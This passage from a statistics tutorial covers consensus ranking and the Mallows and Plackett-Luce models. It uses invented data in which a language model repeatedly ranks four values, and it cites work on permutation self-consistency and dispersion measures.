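Copeland and Kemeny count votes, so under either fault each replaced ranking shifts one vote in the 13 to 7 majority. Three replacements produce a tie, and four reverse the majority. Borda also depends on how far each item moves. Reversing the list moves care down and fairness up by only one place, so it takes more replacements to change the Borda order. The second fault moves each by two places, so it takes fewer.

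Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*. They measure robustness with a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of the data that must change to move the consensus by a given distance. None of the distances they compared gave the most robust consensus at every level. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution reversed more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking.

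Le Caillec and colleagues simulated 3,000 agents that exchange and average rankings of seven items over a network. Some agents started from the exact reverse of the true order. Early in the process, Copeland broke down at lower levels of contamination than Borda, but as the reversed rankings spread, Copeland's errors were smaller than Borda's.

The weak point in every case is a near-tie, because a strict ranking has to put one item above the other. Goibert and colleagues propose allowing ties in the consensus by starting from a Kemeny ranking and merging neighbouring items whose pairwise margins are below a threshold. A pairwise margin is the distance between one half and the share of samples that put one item above the other. With a threshold of 0.2, the invented answers give honesty first, care and fairness tied, and autonomy last, since the margin for care over fairness is 0.15 and the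 next smallest is 0.25.

Ties of this kind are a problem when two items are each close to a third but not to each other. In an example from the same study, B beats C with probability 0.52 and C beats D with probability 0.51, but B beats D with probability 0.70. C could reasonably tie with either B or D, but a three-way tie would hide the clear preference for B over D. The pairwise shares should therefore accompany any consensus that contains ties.

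### Shuffling the list: permutation self-consistency

Researchers began combining repeated answers from language models mainly to improve accuracy. Self-consistency, an earlier method, samples several answers to the same question and selects the most common one. This works poorly for long rankings because two answers may never match exactly, and it doesn't correct for the influence of the order in which the items are listed.

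Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to rankings in *Found in the Middle* and called it permutation self-consistency. They had the model rank a list 20 times, shuffling it before each run, and took the Kemeny ranking of the outputs. On one of the tasks with known answers, sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, the method raised GPT-4's Kendall correlation with the correct order from 0.835, the median of the single runs, to 0.896, and GPT-3.5's from 0.640 to 0.752.

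On average, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the gain from 20, and further shuffles helped much less after the first five to ten. Raising the temperature generally had little effect, but it worsened results on the task of unscrambling sentences. The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the shuffling. Kemeny beat reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each item, in eight of ten comparisons, but the mean difference was only 0.23 points on a 100-point scale. RankVicuna, a model already trained on shuffled lists, gained only 0.4% on average, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from cancelling the effect of list order.

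Tang and colleagues also proved that the method finds the true ranking with enough samples. The proof assumes that each answer orders at least some randomly chosen items correctly and arranges the rest at random. Real models also make errors that persist however the list is arranged. If a model always puts honesty high because the word often comes first in lists of virtues, its ranking of every shuffled list will contain that error, and so will the consensus. An answer key would reveal such an error in arithmetic, but there is no answer key for values. Shuffling can therefore remove the effect of position, but it can't show that the remaining order is right.

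Later work confirmed that varying the order of the items matters more than adding calls. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, asked models to pick the most factual of four answers. Combining results from seven shuffled orders raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 91.3% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 86.3% to 89.7%. Repeating the same order and combining the results in the same way brought no stable gain. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), the model instead ranks several possible answers in each response, and a voting rule such as Borda combines the lists.

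Combining rankings from shuffled lists reduces the effect of list order but doesn't remove it. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models rank 25 films or books for a user. They read the rankings from token probabilities, so list order was the only source of variation. Across 20 shuffles, the mean Kendall correlation between rankings was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and dataset. Using Borda count to combine three shuffles into each ranking raised it to between 0.72 and 0.80. A second batch of shuffles would therefore often give a somewhat different consensus.

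### Measures of dispersion

A consensus ranking doesn't show whether every answer matched it or only a few did, so it needs to be reported with a measure of dispersion. Five such measures are in common use.

The mean Kendall distance can be measured from each answer to the consensus or between all pairs of answers. For the invented answers, the first average is 1.0 and the second, taken over 190 pairs, is 1.61. Dividing each by the six item pairs and converting to a correlation (1 minus twice the result) gives 0.67 and 0.46. If a study reports only "mean Kendall correlation", readers can't tell which version it used. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) uses the average between answers. This also avoids a slight bias, because the consensus is fitted to the answers and therefore lies closer to them than an independent ranking would. Twenty random rankings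 of four items lie an average of about 2.5 from their own Kemeny ranking, compared with 3.0 from a ranking fixed in advance.

The Spearman correlation between two rankings uses the squared difference in each item's rank. If item i moves by dᵢ places, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n³ − n).

Spearman correlation therefore gives large moves more weight than Kendall distance does. FHCA and CHAF are both at Kendall distance 2 from HCFA, but FHCA's Spearman correlation with HCFA is 0.4 and CHAF's is 0.6. FHCA's is lower because it moves fairness by two places, while CHAF moves every item by one. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the invented answers is about 0.54.

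Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, summarizes the agreement of all the rankings at once. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses it to check how far the ranking of models depends on the test settings. For m rankings of n items, let Rᵢ be the sum of item i's ranks and R̄ the mean of those sums. Then

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

The sums in the example are 29, 43, 53 and 75, with a mean of 50. The squared deviations add up to 441 + 49 + 9 + 625 = 1,124, so W = 12 × 1,124/(400 × 60) = 0.562. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when all items have the same mean rank.

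W and the average Spearman correlation contain the same information, since the average equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of rankings. For random rankings, the expected average Spearman correlation is 0 regardless of m, but the expected W is 1/m, which is 0.05 for 20 answers and 0.5 for two. A W of 0.5 from two answers is therefore no sign of agreement, and W values from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable. A significance test can check whether a given W exceeds what chance would produce.

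Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the possible rankings. If ranking r has share p(r), the entropy in bits is −Σᵣ p(r) log₂ p(r). For the invented answers it is 2.34 bits, about the same as for five equally likely rankings. The maximum for four items is 4.58 bits. Entropy ignores how similar the rankings are, so replacing the one AFCH answer with a near neighbour of HCFA such as CHAF would leave it unchanged. It is also of little use for long lists. A thousand sampled rankings of 16 values might all be different, which gives an entropy of 9.97 bits whether they differ by one swap or by fifty.

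The rank variance of each item shows where the scatter lies. Here it also shows how much of it comes from a single answer.

| Value | Rank variance, all 20 answers | Rank variance without AFCH |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Care | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 0.49 | 0.09 |

With all 20 answers, the four values look about equally unsettled. Without the reversed answer, autonomy is almost fixed in last place and honesty varies little, while care and fairness vary as much as before. W is the share of the total variance in ranks that comes from differences between the items' mean ranks. The rest comes from each item's variation around its own mean. For four items, the total variance is always 5. The item variances add up to 2.19, which leaves 2.81 for the differences in mean rank, so W = 2.81/5 = 0.562.

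Removing the answer AFCH raises W from 0.56 to 0.71 and cuts the mean distance from the consensus from 1.0 to 0.74. AFCH is only one of 20 answers, but it accounts for six of the 20 disagreements. A researcher should report the figures with and without such an answer.

A measure of scatter is a poor estimate if it comes from only a few answers. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested whether the disagreement between two shuffles of a list predicted the disagreement among four new shuffles of the same list. Across two models and two recommendation datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.28. When the four shuffles included the original two, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72, but only because the same answers appeared on both sides of the comparison. Predicting from four shuffles instead of two clearly helped in only one of the four combinations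 of model and dataset. Two or three answers per prompt are therefore too few to show which prompts or lists are unstable, and any check has to use answers that were not used in the original measurement.

### What a single figure can hide

Suppose a model answers HCFA ten times and the reverse, AFCH, ten times, perhaps because it misreads the direction of the scale in half of the conversations. Every pair then splits 10 to 10, so W is 0, the mean Kendall distance from any ranking is 3.0, and all 24 rankings tie under Kemeny. A model that ranked the values at random would produce almost the same figures. The two models differ in entropy, which is 1 bit for the first and approaches 4.58 bits for the random one as the number of answers grows. A list of the answers would also show the difference.

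Less extreme splits are easier to miss. If a model answers HCFA ten times and FHCA ten times, the mean distance from HCFA is 1.0, the same as in the invented data, even though the model has two fixed answers and the invented data have one broad cluster with an outlier. The mean ranks are 1.5 for honesty, 2.0 for fairness, 2.5 for care and 4.0 for autonomy, so Borda gives HFCA, which matches neither of the model's answers.

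A table of distances usually shows such patterns. In the invented data, 19 answers lie within distance 2 of the consensus and one lies at distance 6, with none in between. If the answers form two tight groups, the distances between pairs cluster around two values, one for pairs within a group and one for pairs across groups. If the answers split clearly, separate consensus rankings or a mixture model will describe them better than a single consensus ranking.

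High overall agreement can also hide an unsettled pair. If a model gives HCFA ten times and HFCA ten times, W is 0.90 and the mean distance from either ranking is only 0.5, but the model is evenly split on the order of care and fairness. This problem is much worse in long lists. If 16 values form eight neighbouring pairs, and the order of the pairs never changes but the order within each pair is random, W is about 0.99, although the data don't show which value comes first or how seven other pairs of neighbours should be ordered.

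Balanced averages can also hide unstable rankings. Bito and colleagues tested STELLA, a correction that adjusts a model's choices for its position bias. It largely removed the bias, as measured by how often items from each place in the list reached the top five. But the order of the items changed almost completely from one shuffle to the next, with a mean Kendall correlation below 0.13, far lower than without the correction.

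The relevant figure for a claim about two particular values is the share of samples that rank one above the other. In the invented data, 95% of samples rank honesty above autonomy, and 65% rank care above fairness. The W of 0.562 does not show this difference.

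## What does the Mallows model assume?

A consensus ranking and a measure of scatter describe the answers a researcher already has. A probability model also gives the chance of every ranking that has not yet appeared. The statistician Colin Mallows proposed such a model in 1957. It needs only a central ranking, which is the most probable answer, and a number φ between 0 and 1 that sets the dispersion. The probability of a ranking is

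P(ranking) = φ^d / Z,

where d is its Kendall distance from the central ranking and Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one.

If φ is 0, every answer is the central ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. In between, each additional pair of items ordered differently from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. For example, if the central ranking is HCFA and φ = 0.5, HFCA is half as likely as HCFA, and the reversed ranking AFCH is 1/64 as likely.

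The Mallows formula can be derived from choices between pairs of values. Suppose a language model decides each of the six pairs separately, agrees with the central ranking with probability p each time, and starts over whenever its choices form a cycle. The probability of a ranking with d disagreements is then proportional to p^(6 − d) × (1 − p)^d, which is the Mallows formula with φ = (1 − p)/p. The central assumption is that p is the same for every pair, however close or distant the two values are.

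### Building a ranking by insertion

Building the rankings one item at a time gives Z without adding up φ^d over every ranking, which would be impractical for 16 values. The process starts with honesty, the top item of the central ranking HCFA. Care can go below honesty with weight 1 or above it with weight φ. Fairness can go at the bottom with weight 1, one place higher with weight φ, or at the top with weight φ². Autonomy can go in any of four places, with weights 1, φ, φ² and φ³ from bottom to top.

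Each place an item moves up creates exactly one disagreement with the centre, so the product of the weights is φ^d. FHCA, for example, arises when care goes below honesty, fairness goes to the top and autonomy goes to the bottom, which gives 1 × φ² × 1. Every ranking arises in only one way, so the sum over all 24 rankings is the product of the sums for the three steps:

Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)(1 + φ + φ² + φ³).

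Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights at its step gives probabilities, so the construction can also be used to draw random rankings. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) credits this sampling method to Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter (2004). Researchers can use the method to simulate thousands of sets of 20 answers and check whether the real set looks typical of the model.

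### Fitting the model to the 20 answers

For N independent answers, the likelihood is φ raised to the total distance, divided by Z^N. Z does not depend on which ranking is central, so for any φ between 0 and 1 the likelihood is highest when the total distance is smallest. The maximum-likelihood centre is therefore the Kemeny ranking, here HCFA, and the same search methods can find it.

Once the centre is known, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives a simple condition for φ: the expected distance under the model must equal the observed mean distance. As Tang (2019) explains in *Mallows Ranking Models*, the distance is a sum of independent parts, one for each insertion. For four items, the condition is

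φ/(1 + φ) + (φ + 2φ²)/(1 + φ + φ²) + (φ + 2φ² + 3φ³)/(1 + φ + φ² + φ³) = mean distance.

The left side increases with φ, so a computer can solve the equation by trial and error. For the invented data, the mean distance is 1.0, which gives φ ≈ 0.31. The three insertions then go to the bottom with probabilities 0.76, 0.71 and 0.70. The fitted probability of HCFA is their product, about 0.38, compared with 0.35 in the data.

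| Distance from HCFA | Possible rankings | Answers expected out of 20 | Answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.6 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |

Under the model, each answer has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being AFCH, so only about one in 150 sets of 20 answers would contain it. That makes a misread scale a more plausible explanation than chance. Dropping AFCH lowers the mean distance to 0.74 and φ to about 0.23. It also raises the fitted probability of HCFA to 0.49, while its observed share is only 7 out of 19, or 0.37. The close match at the centre in the full data was therefore partly luck. The outlier raised φ enough to hide that more of these answers fall at distance 1 than the model predicts.

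The same procedure works for much larger sets, such as the 15,000 rankings a model judge produced in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

Small sets of answers make a model look more consistent than it is. Tang proves that the estimate of −ln φ, which measures concentration, is too high on average for any number of samples, partly because the centre is estimated from the same answers. For example, 20 random rankings of four items have a mean distance of about 2.5 from their estimated centre, which corresponds to φ ≈ 0.8, although the true value is 1. An estimate of 0.8 from 20 rankings of four items is therefore no evidence of any ordering. Le Caillec and colleagues point out that the centre also becomes impossible to identify as φ approaches 1.

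### One margin for every pair of neighbours

In a Mallows model, every pair of neighbouring items in the central ranking keeps its order with the same probability, 1/(1 + φ). In the example this probability is 0.76, but the observed shares are 0.75 for honesty and care, 0.65 for care and fairness, and 0.85 for fairness and autonomy. The model cannot represent a ranking in which one neighbouring pair is nearly tied and another is clearly ordered.

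Items further apart keep their order more reliably. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) gives a formula for the probability that two items keep their order, which depends only on φ and on how many places separate them. For a gap of two places, the fitted probability is 0.88, while the observed values are 0.85 for honesty over fairness and 0.95 for care over autonomy. For honesty over autonomy, the fitted and observed values are both 0.95.

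Twenty answers are too few to reject the assumption of equal margins. If the true probability were 0.76, care would beat fairness 13 times or fewer in about one in six sets of 20 answers. With 200 answers and the same shares, the number of wins for care over fairness would be almost four standard deviations below the fitted value, and the assumption would be hard to defend.

### Giving each stage its own parameter

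The generalised Mallows model relaxes the assumption by using several values of φ. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, an approach that *Choosing to Rank* (2018) traces to Fligner and Verducci (1986). The ranker picks the top item, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each stage, the ranker skips any available items that the central ranking places above the chosen one. The total number of skips across all stages is the Kendall distance between the ranking and the central ranking. The ordinary model gives a choice that skips s items the weight φ^s, with the same φ at every stage, while the generalised model gives each stage its own φ.

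*The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (Meilă, 2025) gives an example in which the ranking CADBFE comes from the centre ABCDEF. The skips are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, for a total distance of 4. This description is convenient for language models, because a model that writes its list from the top chooses items in the same order.

In the invented data, the average number of skips is 0.55 for first place, 0.30 for second and 0.15 for third. These give φ values of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18, so first place is the least settled. But these parameters describe positions in the list, while the least stable part of the data is the order of a particular pair of values. Alternatively, the insertion construction can use a separate φ for each item, which gives 0.33 for care, 0.43 for fairness and 0.20 for autonomy.

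| Pair | Observed share | One φ | One φ per stage | One φ per inserted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above care | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Care above fairness | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Fairness above autonomy | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The stage version fits the pair of care and fairness no better than the ordinary model does, because its parameter for second place covers every second choice, including those made after care has come first. The insertion version fits all three pairs well. With only 20 answers, though, neither version improves the fit enough to justify two more parameters (the likelihood-ratio statistics are 1.8 and 2.3, and the usual threshold is 6.0).

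### Other distances, including learned ones

Mallows considered Spearman's distance, the sum of squared differences in rank, as well as Kendall distance. *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos, 2019) shows that under Spearman's distance, the maximum-likelihood centre orders items by their mean rank, which is the Borda ranking. Choosing between Kemeny and Borda can therefore be seen as choosing between two assumptions about errors.

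Spearman's distance makes the centre easy to find, but there is no simple formula for Z. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) reports that published counts of rankings at each Spearman distance stop at 14 items, so a list of 16 values would need the paper's approximate method.

Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the distance from the data. They count how many places each item has moved, raise each count to a power α, and add the results. A large α makes long moves much less likely than short ones. They first find a centre using α = 1, which takes little computation, then choose α and the dispersion so that the model's expected distances match the observed ones. The estimated α was about 1.09 for rankings of American college basketball teams and 0.44 for college football,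 so long moves were relatively more common in football.

Under Kendall distance, the reversed answer AFCH is six times as far from HCFA as a ranking with two neighbours swapped. With α = 0.44, it is only 2.6 times as far, so a single reversed list would look much less unusual.

Alimohammadi and Asgari criticise Kendall distance for treating a swap at the top of a list like a swap near the bottom. Their own distance does the same, because swapping any two neighbours moves two items by one place each. Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos note that every Mallows model gives equal probability to all rankings at the same distance from the centre. HFCA and HCAF would have the same probability under any of these distances, although HFCA appeared four times and HCAF twice.

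If AFCH belongs to a separate group of answers, a better remedy is a mixture of Mallows models, each with its own centre. Vitelli and colleagues fit such mixtures with a fixed number of groups. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) extends the approach with nonparametric methods, which generally let the data determine the number of groups.

### What the Bayesian version adds

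Maximum likelihood returns one centre and one φ, but not how certain the centre is. Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos illustrate this with samples of five-item rankings. The mean ranks are exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one sample, and 1.5, 2.1, 2.9, 3.8 and 4.7 in another. Both samples give the same centre, but it is less certain in the second.

The Bayesian version starts with a prior distribution over the centre and concentration and updates it with the answers. Vitelli and colleagues give every ranking the same prior probability of being the centre and use a fairly flat prior for the concentration. Their program moves at random through possible centres and concentrations, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visits in which care ranks above fairness estimates the probability that the true centre has that order. The same visits can be used to estimate how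 likely honesty is to be in the top two.

The method accepts incomplete rankings and paired choices, which is useful when a list is too long to rank in one call. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) updates the posterior as new rankings arrive, so a researcher could watch it while still collecting answers. It also allows for errors in paired choices. However, *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025) reports that with only two to four partial rankings, repeated runs on the same data gave very different centres (Kendall's W was about 0.1).

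Posterior probabilities can also be far too close to 0 or 1, because they depend on the same assumption of equal margins. In the invented data, the total distance is 20 from HCFA and 26 from HFCA. With equal priors and φ fixed at 0.31, the odds in favour of HCFA are φ^(−6), or more than 1,000 to 1. Allowing for uncertainty about φ still leaves odds of several hundred to one, so the probability that care belongs above fairness exceeds 99%.

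The evidence for that order is a split of 13 to 7. If every win rate is equally likely beforehand, this split alone gives a probability of about 90% that care wins more than half the time. The Mallows model gives its higher probability because it also uses the other pairs. Neighbouring values in those pairs mostly keep their order, so the model assumes that care and fairness do too, in which case a true preference for fairness would rarely produce 13 wins for care. If some pairs are closer than others, this extra confidence is unjustified. The posterior should therefore not be the only evidence for the order of a close pair.

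### Comparing φ between lists and temperatures

The same φ implies a smaller share of reversed pairs in a longer list. With φ = 0.31, an answer reverses on average 1 of 6 pairs (17%) when ranking four values, and about 6 of 120 (5%) when ranking 16. Boehmer and colleagues prove that for any fixed φ below 1, this share falls towards zero as the list grows.

With a fixed φ, the Mallows model produces relatively less scatter in longer lists. The insertion construction adds each new item at the bottom of the central ranking, so the added items are increasingly worse than those at the top and rarely overtake them. Real lists often gain items of all qualities. Boehmer and colleagues examined Spotify charts, media rankings of American football teams and stages of the Tour de France, and found that the relative scatter was about the same for short and long lists. In the Spotify data, the estimated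 φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160, a difference that could easily be mistaken for a change in listeners' behaviour.

A proposed normalised version, norm-φ, divides the expected distance from the centre by the expected distance for random rankings. The fitted model matches the observed mean distance, so norm-φ for the invented data is 1.0/3.0, or 0.33. This equals 1 minus the mean Kendall correlation with the consensus, which was 0.67. At the same norm-φ, φ is about 0.31 for four values and 0.62 for 16, so two studies that report these figures may have tested equally consistent language models.

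Norm-φ is the better default for lists of values, but it isn't always right. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that lists of the best smartphones may follow the ordinary model, because a longer list adds worse phones. The ordinary model may also fit a list of four core values that a researcher extends with twelve minor ones.

Temperature changes φ as well. Suppose a model writes one token per value from the top down, and its answers follow a Mallows model at temperature 1. Each choice then has weights φ^s. Temperature T changes these weights to φ^(s/T), so the answers still follow a Mallows model with the same centre, but φ becomes φ^(1/T). Halving the temperature would reduce φ from 0.31 to about 0.095 and raise the probability of HCFA to 75%. The earlier calculation from the observed shares gave 69%, so the Mallows model slightly overstates the effect here.

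Another difficulty is that notation varies. Many studies report θ = −ln φ, where higher values mean less scatter, and Vitelli and colleagues use α = nθ, where n is the number of items. The same fit to the invented data could appear as φ = 0.31, θ = 1.18 or α = 4.7.

### Can token entropy replace φ?

Some recent work on training language models estimates dispersion without collecting repeated rankings. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, start from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on people's choices between two responses. People agree more on some prompts than on others, so they give each prompt a weight that depends on −ln φ. Their estimate of this quantity is

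−ln φ ≈ −k × ln(H/Hmax),

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged along the two responses, Hmax is its largest possible value, and k is a constant. If the model is certain of each token, H is near 0 and the prompt counts as one on which people agree. If all tokens are equally likely, H equals Hmax and φ is 1. In their data, "What is the capital of Kentucky?" came out as a prompt with high agreement and "How do you get over a fear?" as one with low agreement.

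The direct evidence for this estimate comes from a simulation in which Chen and colleagues drew rankings from Mallows models with known φ and computed the entropy of the top and bottom items. The estimate matched the true dispersion. Their trained models also won between 51% and 61% of comparisons against ordinary preference optimization, as judged by GPT-4. This result supports the training method but does not show that the weights measure disagreement, and Chen and colleagues do not establish how the weights contribute to the improvement. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends the estimate to more than two responses and also relies on the simulation as evidence of its accuracy.

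Token entropy has two serious weaknesses as a measure of how much a model's value rankings vary. First, it includes variation in wording, so a model that always ranks the values HCFA but introduces the list in many different ways has high token entropy even though its rankings have no dispersion. Second, the scale is arbitrary, because Chen and colleagues choose k so that the average estimate over a dataset is 1. The estimate can show that one prompt has more dispersion than another in the same dataset, but it doesn't give a value of φ.

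No single k would work even with a perfect measure of entropy. Meilă provides an exact method for the entropy of a Mallows model's rankings, which equals ln Z − ln φ × (expected distance). For four items, this entropy is 67% of the maximum at φ = 0.31 and 98% at φ = 0.8. Recovering the right −ln φ would require k ≈ 3 in the first case and k ≈ 13 in the second. Entropy can therefore put prompts in the right order but give very inaccurate estimates of the differences between them. For ranking a short list of values, φ can be calculated from the mean distance in 20 sampled answers, which avoids these problems.

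## What does the Plackett-Luce model assume?

The Mallows model gives every pair of neighbouring values the same margin. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by giving each value its own strength, a positive number that sets its chance of coming next. Like the generalised Mallows model, it treats a ranking as a series of choices, but here the probabilities at each choice are proportional to the strengths of the values that remain. If γ stands for strength, the probability of HCFA is

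P(HCFA) = γH/(γH + γC + γF + γA) × γC/(γC + γF + γA) × γF/(γF + γA).

The likelihood of several independent answers is the product of their probabilities. Multiplying every strength by the same positive number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the researcher can set one strength to 1. With honesty at 1, the strengths that make the 20 invented answers most probable are about 0.370 for care, 0.166 for fairness and 0.024 for autonomy. The four strengths add up to 1.560, so honesty comes first with probability 1/1.560, or 64%, compared with 65% in the data. The fitted probability of the ranking HCFA is 37%, compared with 35% in the data.

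The Plackett-Luce model suits a language model that writes its list from the top down with one token per value. Sampling at temperature T then raises each strength to the power 1/T, so the answers still follow a Plackett-Luce model. A temperature of 0.5 squares the strengths, which raises the probability of HCFA to 70% and the probability of ranking care above fairness to 83%. The HCFA figure is closer than the Mallows model's to the one calculated earlier from the observed shares.

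### Two items at a time

With only two items, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which care ranks above fairness with probability γC/(γC + γF). The fitted strengths give 0.370/0.536, or 69%, while the observed rate is 65%. Many studies report the logarithm of strength, often as θ or "utility". The difference between two items' logarithms is the log odds of choosing the first over the second.

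A researcher can also split each ranking into its six pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. For the invented data, this gives strengths of about 0.36, 0.18 and 0.03, and puts care above fairness 66% of the time. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, as here, the strengths follow the order of total wins, which is also the Borda order. The two models often agree closely. Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, ranked 14 recommendation algorithms by their results on 89 datasets. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.567 with the rankings on single datasets, compared with 0.558 for Plackett-Luce. The researchers counted near-ties as half a win for each side, which would also work for answers that call two values equally important.

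With four values, the Bradley-Terry model has 3 free parameters for 6 pairs, and with sixteen it has 15 for 120 pairs. The model always implies strong stochastic transitivity (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time.

### Near-synonyms and Luce's axiom

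The Plackett-Luce model assumes Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, under which the ratio between two items' chances of coming first does not depend on what else is on the list. Hunter (2004) shows in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that, as a consequence, the probability of a given order among some items is the same whichever longer list they come from. Researchers can therefore combine rankings of different subsets, as Kim and colleagues did with their groups of six texts.

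The axiom is likely to fail when a list contains near-synonyms. With the fitted strengths, the language model picks honesty over care 73% of the time. Suppose the researcher adds truthfulness and sincerity, and the language model treats all three words as names for the same value. The three words would share the 73%, about 24% each, and care would keep its 27%. Care would be the most common first choice even though it usually loses to each of the three in a paired choice. The Plackett-Luce model would give each of the three words a strength of 1 and predict that care comes first in 0.370/3.370, or 11%, of answers.

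Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, because painting half of a city's buses another colour should not make drivers switch to the bus. Researchers can fix the problem in a list of values by merging near-synonyms before collecting data. They can check for it by removing one value and testing whether the ratios between the others change.

### Fitting by repeated updates

No formula gives the best strengths directly, but a simple iteration finds them. Each step computes

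new γᵢ = wᵢ / Σ (1 / total current strength of the available values),

where wᵢ is the number of answers in which value i is not last. The sum runs over every choice between two or more values in which i was still available.

For the invented data, all strengths start at 1. Honesty is available for all 20 first choices, 7 second choices and 1 third choice, so its sum is 20/4 + 7/3 + 1/2 = 7.83. It is last in only one answer, so its new strength is 19/7.83, or 2.43. The same calculation gives 1.45 for care, 1.03 for fairness and 0.14 for autonomy. Dividing all four by honesty's strength gives 1, 0.60, 0.42 and 0.06, and repeating these steps brings them to the final values.

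Hunter explains why this works. The log-likelihood contains terms of the form −ln x, where x is a sum of strengths, and these terms make it hard to maximise over one strength at a time. For any positive y,

−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y,

and the two sides are equal when x = y. Setting y to the current value of the sum and replacing each −ln x with the right-hand side produces a simpler function that lies below the log-likelihood (it "minorises" it) and touches it at the current strengths. The strengths are now in separate terms, and the update formula gives the maximum. Since the simpler function never lies above the log-likelihood, a step that raises the first cannot lower the second. This is the minorise-maximise, or MM, algorithm. Hunter used it to rank 83 racing drivers from 36 races in the 2002 NASCAR season. It converged in 26 steps and needed about one sixty-fifth of the arithmetic of a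 modified Newton–Raphson method.

### When the estimates diverge

The iteration converges to finite strengths only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group beats some item in the other at least once. Hunter credits this condition to Ford (1957).

One violation is an item that always wins or always loses. In the invented data, autonomy avoids last place in only three answers, AFCH and the two HCAF answers. Without those three, every reduction in autonomy's strength would make the data more probable, so the estimate would shrink towards zero and never reach a best value. Removing AFCH alone cuts the strength from 0.024 to about 0.010. Hunter had to drop four drivers for this reason, because they finished last in every race they entered. The problem is common at low temperatures, where many pairs come out in the same order every time.

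The other violation is a disconnected set of comparisons. If a researcher splits 16 values into two lists of eight with no value in common, multiplying all the strengths in one list by 100 leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data contain no information about how values in one list compare with values in the other. Including a few values in both lists would connect them.

Regularisation keeps the estimates finite by adding a mild assumption that strengths are not extreme. The software package described in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) does this by adding comparisons with a hypothetical item. Suppose care beats autonomy in 20 out of 20 paired choices, and each value also receives one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the hypothetical item. The estimated win rate for care over autonomy is then about 97% instead of 100%. With half a win and half a loss it is about 98%, so the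 figure depends partly on how many imaginary comparisons the researcher chooses to add. Regularisation also makes it possible to place disconnected lists relative to each other, but their relative position then comes from the added assumption rather than the data.

### Most important first, or least important first

A ranker could also work from the bottom, picking the least important value first, then the least important of the rest. Applying the Plackett-Luce formula to this process gives a different model. *Choosing to Rank* cites Luce's proof that, for three or more items, the two versions produce the same probabilities only if all rankings are equally likely. The Mallows model doesn't have this asymmetry, because reversing every answer reverses the central ranking and leaves φ unchanged.

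Fitting the model to the 20 answers from least to most important gives each value a strength that reflects how likely it is to be ranked last. The strengths are 1 for autonomy, 0.169 for fairness, 0.085 for care and 0.032 for honesty.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted from the top down | Fitted from the bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above care | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Honesty above fairness | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
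| Honesty above autonomy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Care above fairness | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Care above autonomy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Fairness above autonomy | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Both versions give HCFA and similar shares. The data are about 15 times as likely under the top-down version, which is modest evidence for it.

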